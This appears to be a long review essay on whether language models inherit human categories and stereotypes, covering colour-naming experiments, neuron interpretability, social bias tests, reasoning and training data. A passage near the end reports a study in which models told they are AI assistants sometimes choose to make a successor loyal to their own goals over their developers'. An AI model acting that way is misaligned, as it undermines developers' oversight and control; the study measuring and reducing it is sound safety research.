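The second experiment used iterated learning, a method from psychology. One learner sees a few examples of a made-up vocabulary and then has to name everything, including things that were not in the examples. A sample of those answers is used to teach the next learner, and the process repeats. Because each learner has to guess the missing names, the vocabulary gradually comes to reflect what the learners find natural.

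Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved a precise version of this in 2007, for ideal learners who all reason by Bayes' rule from the same starting assumptions. Let P(L) be how probable a learner considers vocabulary L before seeing any examples. After seeing examples d, the learner adopts vocabulary L′ with probability P(L′|d). If the previous learner's vocabulary was itself distributed according to P(L), the examples have distribution P(d), and the next learner adopts L′ with probability

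Σ P(L′|d) P(d) = P(L′), summing over all possible examples d.

Once the chain matches the learners' starting assumptions, it stays there, and under fairly mild conditions it reaches that point from any start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that learners give a tidy vocabulary a starting probability of 80 per cent and a messy one 20 per cent. Each learner sees a single example, which points to the right vocabulary 70 per cent of the time. If the first vocabulary is messy, the chance that the vocabulary is tidy is 71 per cent after one learner, 79 per cent after two and about 80 per cent from then on.

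Jing Xu, Mike Dowman and Griffiths had run such chains with people in 2013. They started twenty chains with random colour vocabularies of two to six invented words and passed each vocabulary down thirteen generations. The vocabularies became more regular and came to resemble those of real languages.

Imel and Zaslavsky repeated this with four models that had done well at naming in English: Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. Llama was poor at English naming compared with the best two, but better than most. Each prompt gave a model examples of number triples labelled with made-up words, and called the numbers only "features", without mentioning colour. The model then named all 330 chips, and a sample of its answers went into the next prompt. They used vocabularies of two to six words, as in the human experiment, and added a harder version with fourteen words and 84 examples.

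In all four models, the random vocabularies became more like human ones and more efficient, coming close to the theoretical limit after about four generations. But only Gemini produced the full range of complexity found in human languages. The other three settled on simple systems that were efficient for their size but made fewer distinctions than many languages do. In the fourteen-word version, most of the models switched to simple systems almost immediately.

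The researchers suggest that the difference comes from how well a model can learn from many examples in a single prompt. If so, the simplicity reflects a limit on learning during the task, and a model that learns better from examples would keep more categories. The results from three of the four models may therefore reflect a bias toward simplicity more than a human-like compromise between simplicity and accuracy.

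In a further check, the researchers shifted each final vocabulary around the colour wheel, so that its categories kept their shapes but covered different colours. This made Gemini's vocabularies clearly less efficient and less like human ones, so the positions of their category boundaries mattered. The results for the other models were less conclusive.

Gemini could hardly have copied a vocabulary of five invented words from English, so Imel and Zaslavsky have a good case that imitation is not the whole explanation. But their test does not remove human influence. Web pages are full of red, green and blue values next to colour names, and a model might recognise such numbers without being told what they are. In the English test, the best models named colours much less well when given coordinates that are closer to human vision but presumably rarer online, so the researchers used red, green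 and blue values for the chains. Gemini may have learned from human text which colours are similar, and then applied its own tendency to form compact groups.

A small extra experiment partly addresses this. Gemini used four invented words to name 64 circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. It did poorly when the circles were given as pairs of numbers, but when it was given pictures, its categories became more compact over the generations. This suggests that the preference is not limited to colour. However, the published examples are only four chains from one model, and the researchers did not measure whether these categories were efficient.

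### Word meanings and context

Most human categories are more complex than colours. A word's meaning also involves how it feels, whether the thing is alive and what it is for. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) tested whether language models share these aspects of meaning. Twenty Mandarin speakers and five models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, rated 766 nouns and verbs on ten scales, including motion, space, emotion, social content and animacy (roughly, how much the word has to do with living things).

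The models' ratings were broadly similar to people's, and larger models' ratings were closer, though not reliably for emotion and animacy. The scales were also related differently, with animacy distinct from the others in the models' ratings and space the most distinct in people's.

The researchers then looked at brain activity. The words came from eight stories that one person had told while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields from their brain, and 22 listeners heard recordings of the stories in the same kind of scanner. Overall, the models' ratings helped predict the listeners' brain activity from the speaker's about as well as human ratings did. But the patterns behind the predictions differed, most of all for animacy, emotion and social content.

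Hong and colleagues think this is because people learn these aspects of meaning partly through their bodies and through dealing with others, which text only describes. That is plausible, but the study can't show it because it included no models with such experience for comparison. The trend with size is also rough, because the researchers had to rank the models using outside estimates of their size. Still, the results show that a model can predict human responses well overall while organising meanings differently, so good overall agreement is not enough to show that a model has acquired human categories in detail.

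People also know when a generalisation about a category stops applying. They know that aeroplanes are fast, that red aeroplanes are fast too, and that an aeroplane with a broken engine may not be. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tested twelve models on 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as lemons and yellow. Some pairs were about nationality or gender, and the overall results combine these with the pairs about objects. The models had only been pre-trained, with no training to follow instructions.

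The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the feature after different openings. A model that had learned the category should give "fast" a higher probability after "Airplanes with strong engines are" than after "Airplanes are". The probability should be about the same after "Red airplanes are" as after "Airplanes are", lower after "Airplanes with broken engines are" and lowest after "Slow airplanes are".

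| Comparison | How often models got it right |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant detail leaves the expectation about the same | 71 per cent in the smallest model, up to 96 per cent in larger ones |
| A supporting detail raises it | 82 per cent in the smallest model, about 50 per cent in the largest |
| A weakening detail lowers it below an irrelevant one | 45 to 58 per cent |
| A contradiction lowers it further than a weakening detail | 10 to 24 per cent |

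Guessing would score about 50 per cent on most of these comparisons, so larger models became better at keeping the generalisation but not at adjusting it. The last row is far below chance, which a lack of knowledge alone would not explain. Perhaps "slow" and "fast" often appear in the same sentences, so a model that reads "slow" becomes more likely to predict "fast". If so, the models were relying partly on word associations where people would think about aeroplanes.

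Mun and colleagues also compared the models' performance with how their training text described each category. The correlations were weak, and only two were statistically significant. To test cause and effect, they trained a small model of 68 million weights on children's stories into which they had inserted facts about two invented categories, such as that "pezzdens" are fast. When the text only repeated the bare fact, the model applied it despite irrelevant details in 90 per cent of comparisons, but supporting details raised its expectation in only 3 per cent. When the text gave conditions under which the fact held or failed, supporting details raised the model's expectation in 62 per cent of comparisons, but it applied the fact despite irrelevant details in only 35 per cent. A mixture of all kinds of text gave the best overall score, but it was only 51 per cent.

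Models learn generalisations from human text, but how flexibly a model applies them depends on how people wrote them down. People often leave out the exceptions because readers already know them. A model could therefore learn a cruder version of a category than the writers had in mind.

### Forming categories and memorising examples

A model could in principle predict its training text by memorising it, without forming any categories. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) examined when models memorise and when they form categories, by training very small models on invented languages with known categories.

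One language had sixty words, divided into six categories of ten. Every sentence had six words, with the categories in one of two permitted orders. The researchers trained the models on some sentences and tested them on new combinations of the words that followed the same rules. A model that has learned nothing needs 6 log₂ 60, or about 35.4 bits, to specify a sentence. A model that has learned the categories and the rules but memorised nothing needs 1 + 6 log₂ 10, or about 20.9 bits. A model that needs fewer than 20.9 bits per training sentence must have memorised something about those sentences.

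Early in training, the number of bits needed fell towards 20.9 for both old and new sentences. The models were learning the categories from the start, rather than storing sentences first and finding patterns later. After much longer training, the larger models needed fewer than 20.9 bits for the old sentences and more and more for the new ones. They had begun to memorise, and they modelled the categories less well. The smallest model stayed close to 20.9 bits for both.

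These models were tiny, and by the end they had seen each training sentence more than a hundred times, so the later stage of training may be a poor guide to commercial systems. In the early stage, which is more relevant here, the models treated the words in each category as a group even though the words had nothing in common except where they appeared in sentences. This is good evidence that such networks tend to form categories whenever the data contain any, but not that they tend to form human ones, because the researchers had assigned the words to categories at random.

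### Concepts in single neurons

Researchers can also look for categories in a trained model's neurons, the simple processing units that make up the network. A neuron that was active only for cars would suggest that the network has a category of cars.

For several years, many researchers thought that few neurons responded to a single concept. The AI company Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to a mixture of seemingly unrelated things. In a well-known image network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore began to train a second network to separate the concepts in the first.

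Several recent studies suggest that this view was too pessimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in one open language model have a single main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata stresses that these figures depend on where one sets the thresholds.

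*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) looked instead at what neurons add to a model's output. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that a model's workings can be described as concisely with neurons as with the concepts extracted by a second network.

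A readable neuron may not show that a language model thinks in human categories. People are good at finding names, and they may call a neuron readable just because they can name what it responds to. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". People can follow that history even though they had no category for it beforehand. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that helps to produce the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. "Things called John" is easy to understand and useful for predicting the next word, but people rarely group things that way for any other purpose.

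A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts which text will activate the neuron. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had an AI system write short descriptions of neurons. A second model then used the descriptions to judge which passages would activate each neuron, and was right 95 per cent of the time. The descriptions must therefore be informative, but the model only had to distinguish these passages from random text, and it is fairly easy to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. The test does not show whether the neuron treats borderline cases as a person would. Tigges and colleagues also note that whether a neuron seems to have one meaning can depend on what one counts as a single concept.

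Even if every neuron matched a human category, the model might combine them in unfamiliar ways. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word they process. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A judgement that depends on so many neurons could follow a boundary that none of the neurons' descriptions mentions.

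Cammarata's work on image networks gives a clearer sign of human influence, which may come from the training labels. Small versions of a network had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. Developers usually train networks of this type on photographs that people have already labelled by category, and training a network to give the answer "sports car" could easily produce a neuron for sports cars.

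Readable neurons show that people can understand many of the categories models use, but not that models use the same categories as people. A stricter test would compare where models and people draw the boundaries of a category. For example, researchers could check whether a neuron described as detecting birds responds more to robins than to penguins, and how strongly it responds to bats.

### Copying or a shared bias

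Copying from human text adequately explains the evidence for everyday objects. Simple methods that only track which words appear together recover much of the human grouping, so we don't need to suppose that large models have a special preference for categories such as furniture. Few texts list the members of a category, so the models copy only in a loose sense, by picking up the grouping from the way people use the words.

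Copying explains the colour chains less well. All four models moved towards efficient systems even though they started with random vocabularies of invented words. A bias towards compact categories explains this better, and the experiments on invented languages show that even tiny networks tend to form categories. But the bias led to the same range of systems as in people only in Gemini. Imel and Zaslavsky say they do not know where this bias comes from, and it could itself be a product of training on human text.

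The two explanations are compatible. Most likely, these networks tend to form categories, and human text largely determines which ones. Model and human categories could also be similar because the structure of the world affects both.

The inheritance argument's premise about prediction therefore holds for broad categories but is less certain for typicality, emotion and exceptions. There is less evidence for the next step, that a machine uses these categories in its own judgements. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off to see how the output changed, and found that the neurons a model relies on to recall a fact generally represent concepts related to that fact. So models do use recognisable concepts when they predict words. But a model that groups robins with sparrows when predicting words might still ignore the grouping when it has detailed measurements of a particular bird.

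## Do these models acquire human stereotypes about people?

Caliskan and colleagues found human stereotypes in word embeddings several years before chatbots became popular. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words. If someone sorts "tulip" faster when flowers share a response key with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, psychologists infer that the person associates flowers with pleasantness. The researchers used distances between embeddings in place of reaction times.

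Unlike embeddings, chatbots answer questions and choose between applicants, so a chatbot might encode a stereotype without stating it, or make decisions based on one that it never states.

### Passing direct tests of bias

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave OpenAI's GPT-4 three standard tests of bias, and it did well on all three. One test describes two people and asks a question that the description doesn't answer, such as which of two unemployed people didn't work hard enough. In 98 per cent of cases, GPT-4 correctly replied that there was not enough information.

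The researchers then gave two less direct tests to eight models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and four open models based on Meta's Llama. All had been further trained on human feedback.

The word association test gives a model a shuffled list of words and asks it to write one of two names or group labels after each. With the names Julia and Ben, the list might include "wedding" and "office". The score is

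(share of Julia's words that are about home) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1.

A score of 1 means that every answer fits the stereotype, and 0 means no lean either way. In one run, GPT-4 had to write "boy" or "girl" after each of fourteen school subjects. It wrote "boy" after five of the seven sciences and "girl" after five of the seven humanities, which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another run, it had to write "black" or "white" after each of eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words. It wrote "white" after every pleasant word and "black" after every unpleasant one, which scores 1.

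The tests covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with 33,600 prompts. The models showed a consistent bias on 19 of the 21. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) later ran the word test on four newer models and found an average bias score of 0.49. They used only the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias before, so an average over all 21 would probably be lower.

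These answers show that the models have learned the associations and will produce them when the question is indirect. The answers are weaker evidence that the models rely on those associations. The model must put one of two labels after "horrible", with no option to decline, and "black" and "white" have associations that have nothing to do with people. Someone who rejects the stereotype might give the same answers if asked to guess which words go together.

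The decision test comes closer to measuring reliance. The model writes short profiles of two people and then decides who gets which role. In one prompt, GPT-4 described a married couple, Julia and Ben, who would each lead a workshop, one on weddings and the other on management. It tended to give Julia the wedding workshop. In another, it tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretary's job and the White candidate for an executive's. Decisions disadvantaged the stereotyped group for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though the bias was weaker than in the word associations. The models refused to make about 20 per cent of the decisions but never refused to do the word lists.

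GPT-4's word associations also predicted its decisions. A one-point rise in the word score, such as from no lean to a complete match with the stereotype, multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so the link may partly reflect GPT-4 keeping its decision consistent with its word list.

GPT-4 can rely on a stereotype it has learned even when it doesn't voice it. It overwhelmingly disagrees with the statement that women are bad at managing people, yet it gives the management workshop to Ben.

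Much of this depends on asking the model to compare two people. When GPT-4 wrote a single profile and answered yes or no about that person, it was less biased, and recommended science to female students almost as readily as humanities. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in ten more recent open models. On most tests, the models treated men and women much alike when asked about one person at a time. They showed clear preferences when asked to choose between two people, even when their answers described the choice as random. In those cases, on most tests, the models usually picked the same group again after the researchers swapped the order of the options. A hiring system that scores each applicant separately may therefore be safer than one that ranks applicants against each other.

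Models also do worse when a description only hints at someone's group. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on stories about two people, with questions that the stories didn't answer and "unknown" as a possible reply. When the story named each person's group, the eight open models replied "unknown" 87 per cent of the time on average. When it gave only a hint, such as that one person had wrinkles or prayed namaz (the Muslim daily prayers), the average fell to 27 per cent, and the models' guesses leaned towards the stereotype. Irrelevant details, such as owning a blue pen, had almost no effect. The three commercial models also guessed more often when given only hints, but their guesses leaned much less towards the stereotype.

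Some of these guesses have some basis. Older people have more trouble remembering things on average, so wrinkles are weak evidence about who forgot a party. But the models could have replied "unknown", and they usually did when the story used the word "old". Their training seems to have made them more careful about labels like "old" than about the people those labels describe.

In both studies, the bias mostly disappeared when the text contained enough information to answer the question. The models relied on group membership mainly when that information was missing.

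### Training text as the cause

If models show the same stereotypes as people, that is only indirect evidence that the models learned them from human text. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested this explanation by changing the text used to train models.

Researchers had 56 models write two thousand sentences each, half beginning "We are" and half "They are". A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Across the models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 per cent higher for "we" than for "they", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115 per cent higher for "they" than for "we". In web text of the kind developers use for training, these differences were 68 and 69 per cent. On each measure, more than forty of the models were statistically indistinguishable from the human average.

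The researchers then trained some small, older models further on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The extra odds that a sentence about "us" was positive rose from 86 to 361 per cent, and the extra odds that a sentence about "them" was negative rose from 82 to 550 per cent. They repeated the training on one model, GPT-2, without the posts' positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them". Its biases ended up about the same as before any training on the posts, or lower.

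Since only the text differed between these versions of GPT-2, the text must have caused the difference. This is good evidence for the inheritance argument's claim that models pick up presumptions from human records. It doesn't show that all bias comes from the text, since a learner can also form a bias about an invented group from too few examples. The experiment also provides little evidence about decisions, because completing a sentence that begins "They are" tests whether a model voices a bias, not whether it acts on one.

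The models wrote as "we" although they didn't belong to any group. People favour their own group partly because it is theirs, as the schoolboys in Tajfel's experiments did, but a model can produce a similar pattern just by imitating people.

Models could share human stereotypes but store them differently. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) compared people with two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*. For people and for each model, they built three word networks from about 12,000 starting words. The first linked each word to the words it brings to mind, the second to the words in its definition, and the third to its synonyms, opposites, and broader and narrower terms. They then simulated activity spreading along the links to see whether "woman" activated "nurse" more strongly than "man" did.

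In the human networks, gender stereotypes were strongest in the free associations and much weaker in the definitions and categories. That makes sense, because being male is not part of the definition of a doctor. The models' networks showed no such consistent pattern. Their category links were often just associations. For example, the models were likely to give something like "table" as the opposite of "chair", although a chair has no opposite.

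The researchers conclude that structured knowledge helps people to regulate bias but doesn't help these models. The comparison is not quite fair, because the human definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database that specialists compiled, while the models had to produce theirs on request. Ordinary people might also do worse if they had to define 12,000 words. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that small models separate a word's meaning from its usual associations.

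### Making groups look more alike than they are

A model can stereotype a group without saying anything bad about it, by describing all its members in the same way. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote stories about people from different groups in response to otherwise identical prompts. The stories about Chinese people mentioned kung fu, and those about Latina women often called them passionate and vibrant. Another study in the survey found that models describe subordinate groups more uniformly than dominant ones, particularly when the groups are racial.

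*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found a similar pattern when five models posed as members of various groups and described themselves. Their self-descriptions varied much less when they posed as nonbinary people than when they posed as men. They also varied less when the models posed as Hispanic or Middle Eastern people than as members of other ethnic groups.

These comparisons are between sets of model answers. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) compared models with people and found that the models' answers varied less than people's for every group, including dominant ones. The answers were also often closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to what its members wrote about themselves. For Black men and women, a typical name in the prompt tended to produce a more realistic portrayal than an explicit label did.

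Part of the explanation is probably that models repeat themselves regardless of which group they are writing about. Hu and colleagues mention earlier work in which ChatGPT, when asked for jokes, mostly told the same 25. A model that repeats jokes will probably repeat characters too, which would make every group look more uniform. But this doesn't explain why some groups look more uniform than others.

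The resemblance to outsiders' imitations suggests that the training text is partly responsible. If outsiders write much of what the web says about a minority, a model will learn their simplified version. People also tend to see outsiders as alike, perhaps because they have limited capacity for detail about them. A model with plenty of capacity could still learn to portray those groups as alike from what people wrote. Models can also leave minorities out altogether. The review *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) notes that when a prompt doesn't specify a group, models disproportionately write about majority populations.

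Uniform portrayals could affect the hiring system even if it estimated the average for each age group correctly. A system that underestimates how much workers under twenty-five differ from one another will put too much weight on their average and too little on each applicant's work history. But it isn't clear that a model that writes uniform stories will also make uniform estimates.

### Model size

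Results so far are mixed on whether larger models stereotype less than smaller ones. If human limits were the only source of stereotypes, we might expect them to. Bai and colleagues found that larger models tended to have stronger word associations, but size made no clear difference to their decisions. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were very slightly more hostile to "them" and no more favourable to "us". Vedula and colleagues found no reliable trend. The bias score for stories with hints was 0.28 for a model with about 4 billion weights, 0.39 for one with 70 billion and 0.33 for one with 120 billion.

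The clearest evidence that bias grows with size comes from Marcuzzi and colleagues. Among twelve open models, the larger ones had stronger gender preferences in forced choices on three of the five main tests. But in two of those three tests, models judged whether sentences that went against a stereotype were more unusual than sentences that fitted it. Models judged that they were, and a larger model might do this more consistently because it knows better what people usually write. In the third, models chose who should get some advantage, and they tended to favour women over men. This bias differs from the traditional human one and may come from further training.

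These studies show little sign that size alone removes stereotypes, and only weak evidence that it makes models rely on them more. None tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### Further training

Further training changes what models say about groups. When Hu and colleagues compared models of the same size with and without training to follow instructions, the trained ones were less hostile to "them", but not significantly less favourable to "us". The commentary *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that such training teaches a model to state the unbiased answer but doesn't remove the biased association that drives its decisions.

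Two studies followed bias through the stages of training in OLMo, a family of open models whose developers publish intermediate versions. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) used pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. A small version of OLMo 2 preferred the stereotypical sentence in 59 to 60 per cent of pairs (50 per cent would be neutral) after every reported stage of further training. These figures start after the first stage, in which developers train the model on example answers, so they don't show that stage's effect.

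*Monocultural Biases* (2026) did measure the effect of the first stage, on hiring decisions by OLMo 3. That stage increased the model's age bias, and later stages hardly changed the bias. The first stage also produced the largest increase in how much applicants' qualifications affected the model's decisions. The study stresses that this result comes from one model, but the result shows that a model can give more weight to individual evidence without giving less to group membership.

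Developers also seem to train against some stereotypes more than others. Across the open models that Vedula and colleagues tested with hints, bias was lowest for gender, the subject of about half of all research on bias in language technology. It was highest for caste, with an average score of 0.60.

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models refused more often to link groups with negative descriptions than with positive ones. For caste, the refusal rates were 8.7 per cent for negative descriptions and 1.0 per cent for positive ones. A model trained to refuse in this way might not call a lower caste impure but would still call a higher one pure. The researchers work for a company that sells AI security. Their broader claim that models counter stereotypes on direct questions doesn't fit all their figures. When the models did answer direct questions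 about which group should get a role or resource, they chose the stereotypical option 98 per cent of the time.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, which could reduce stereotyping if the reasoning shows that there is no evidence about the individual. Three studies from 2026 measured the effect, and their results conflict. In the table, 0 means no lean, and positive scores mean a lean towards the stereotype.

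| Study | Test | Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apsel and Jones | Word associations | Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Apsel and Jones | Word associations | GPT-4.1 without reasoning, o3 with it | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Apsel and Jones | Word associations | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Apsel and Jones | Word associations | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |
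| Vedula and colleagues | Stories with hints, "unknown" allowed | Average of eight open models | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Marcuzzi and colleagues | Gender questions without enough information, forced choice | Average of ten open models | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The scores come from different tests, so they can only be compared within a row. The difference between GPT-4.1 and o3 may not be due to reasoning alone, because they are separate models. The average for the stories with hints also combines very different results: reasoning cut one model's score by 92 per cent and slightly raised another's.

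The results may conflict mainly because some tests let a model decline to choose and others don't. The forced-choice questions and the stories with hints both come from an older set of questions called BBQ. When Marcuzzi and colleagues added "prefer not to answer" as an option, their models chose it for at least 80 per cent of the BBQ questions. Reasoning may lead a model to decline, as it should, when it has that option, but if the model has to name someone, reasoning may just produce a justification for the choice. This doesn't explain every result, because reasoning also reduced Claude's bias on the word association test, which offers no neutral answer.

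Apsel and Jones also tested words that have nothing to do with social groups. "Cause" is a neutral word but often appears near bad things, as in "cause damage", while "restore" often appears near good ones. Models without reasoning linked words like "cause" with bad things and words like "restore" with good things, and reasoning did not weaken these links. Reasoning therefore seems more likely to give Claude and o3 a chance to apply what their developers taught them about social bias than to make models ignore associations in general.

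Researchers who read the models' reasoning also disagree about what goes wrong. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) examined 300 wrong answers, mostly from BBQ, and found that 85 per cent repeated a stereotype that the text didn't support and used it as the main justification. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) examined 257 pieces of reasoning about gender and found that openly biased statements were only one of several behaviours that went with biased answers. Larger models in that study reasoned more coherently but showed no fewer of the behaviours responsible for biased answers. Reading a hiring system's reasoning might therefore reveal only some of its reliance on age.

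### Predicting people who stereotype

A sceptic could say that many of these results show only that models understand people. A novelist can write a bigoted character without sharing the character's views. A model might likewise represent the presumption that young staff oversleep, but only to predict managers who believe it. Such knowledge is useful because, as Bai and colleagues point out, a model with no biased associations at all might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

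One way to study this is to vary whose opinion a model is asked to give. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) asked models to rate Straattaal, a way of speaking Dutch that developed among young people of many ethnic backgrounds. Most of the models gave stereotypical ratings, especially about social class. But Qwen3-30B seems to have been roughly neutral except when told to answer as a member of the group that uses Straattaal, when its ratings went against the stereotype. A model can evidently switch between viewpoints, but this result doesn't show which one it uses when none is specified.

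The objection works best for sentence completions and word lists, and is less convincing for decisions. If a hiring system lowers its estimate for young applicants because a manager would, the label has still changed the estimate, and the applicant is no better off because the system was imitating a prejudiced manager. But whether a model is only imitating managers does matter for what to expect from future models, because a model that is might stop if someone asked it to be accurate.

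An experiment could distinguish the two by asking a model what attendance a typical manager would expect from each past applicant and what attendance the applicant actually had. The researchers would need a firm where age did not help predict attendance once work history was known, and would have to give the model enough of the firm's records to learn this. They would then change "under twenty-five" to "over forty" and ask both questions again.

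Suppose the model's prediction of the manager's guess rises from 85 to 92 per cent. If its own estimate stays at 90, the model can predict the presumption without relying on it. If its own estimate rises too, it is relying on the label despite the evidence. Researchers could also find the internal activity that encodes managers' presumptions, switch it off, and check whether the model's own estimate changes. Marcuzzi and colleagues note that they examined only outputs, so their study cannot identify such mechanisms.

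### The label "AI"

Models also learn what people assume about AI. Hodgeson worries that a model will learn from the internet that it is an AI, learn from science fiction that AIs are villains like HAL, and then behave like a villain. People do something similar when they act as they think a soldier or a parent should.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added millions of artificial news articles, stories, research papers and other documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the training text. AIs behaved badly in the documents for one version and well in those for the other. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant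 and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action, such as making its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own.

| Training text | Bad choices on questions that the added documents covered | Bad choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51 per cent | 40 per cent |
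| Well-behaved AIs added | 9 per cent | 6 per cent |

Hodgeson seems to have been right that what people write about AIs affects how a model behaves when it is told that it is one. Adding examples of well-behaved AIs to the training text had a large effect, although adding more villains had little. The difference partly survived further training. When the researchers then asked the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained with well-behaved AIs made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the version trained on ordinary text. After this training, even the version with extra villains did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when the model has seen clear examples of it.

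The sceptic's objection also applies here. When told that it is an AI assistant, a model that has only learned to predict text may just be predicting what an AI in a story would choose. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question also doesn't show what it would do when it can act.

Tice and colleagues found that adding the documents only in the last tenth of pre-training gave most of the benefit of the good examples, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model instead of training one from scratch. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

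These experiments support the inheritance argument's claim that a model's presumptions come from its training text, but they also show that developers can change those presumptions by changing the text. Developers could try to change a model's presumptions about workers under twenty-five, for example, by adding a few million stories about punctual young workers. If the stories were too flattering, the model would learn a different wrong presumption.

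## Would more memory and computing power make coarse categories unnecessary?

Experiments on current language models test the abundance argument only weakly, because the argument is about machines with far more memory and computing power. It is strongest for an imaginary machine that already knows every relevant probability. In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, Yudkowsky says that such a mind would have "everything necessary for inference" and so no reason to draw boundaries around groups of things.

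Suppose a hiring system had a table that gave, for every possible combination of facts about an applicant, the probability that such an applicant would turn up for a shift. The system could look up each applicant's probability directly. If age made a difference on top of the other facts, the table would show exactly how much. Sorting applicants into "reliable" and "unreliable" first could only lose information.

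Filling in the table is harder than storing it. With forty yes-or-no facts about each applicant, the table has 2⁴⁰ rows, or about 1.1 trillion. At one byte per row, it would fit on an ordinary hard drive. But it has more than a hundred rows for every person alive, so nearly all of them would describe nobody the firm has ever employed. To fill in an empty row, the system has to generalise from people who differ from the applicant in some ways, assuming that the differences don't matter much. This is why Yudkowsky thinks the probabilities come from drawing the category boundaries, rather than the boundaries from the probabilities.

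In Yudkowsky's example, a learner predicts which days are good for tennis. Four facts about the weather give 24 kinds of day, and there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, ways to divide these into good and bad. A learner that treats all these divisions as equally likely can predict nothing about a kind of day it has not seen, because that day is good in exactly half of the divisions that fit the days it has seen. A learner that considers only simple rules, such as "warm and humid", has 109 to choose from, and each new day can rule out about half of those that remain. Even with forty yes-or-no facts, about 64 examples could be enough to find the right simple rule, if there is one.

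A machine with unlimited memory would still need an inductive bias, but not necessarily coarse categories. A hiring system could give more weight to past employees who shared more facts with the applicant, without sorting anyone into a class. It would still treat people as alike, but only by degrees, and "under twenty-five" would be one shared fact among forty.

### Predicting fruit choices with limited capacity

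Real machines have some capacity, but not unlimited capacity. Taylor-Davies and Quillien explored the range between these extremes with simulations. In the first, an observer predicts which of three fruits each person in a simulated population will choose next. The observer knows which of three groups the person belongs to and 15 of the person's earlier choices. As in the information bottleneck, it predicts from a summary with a capacity limit, C.

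The researchers gave each group randomly drawn average tastes, and then gave each person tastes that varied around their group's average. People usually chose fruits they liked, but not always. The researchers controlled how similar the members of a group were with a ratio, ρ:

ρ = variation within groups ÷ variation between groups.

A group label predicts a member's tastes very well when ρ is close to zero, because members then have nearly identical tastes, but it doesn't help much when ρ is high.

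For each value of ρ, the researchers generated 50 populations and calculated approximately the best summary at each level of capacity. They measured stereotyping by comparing how much the summary, Z, kept of the group label, G, and of the individual's past choices, E:

I(Z;G)/H(G) − I(Z;E)/H(E).

H(G) is the total information in the label, and H(E) is the total information in the past choices. A score above zero means the summary kept a larger fraction of the label's information than of the choices' information.

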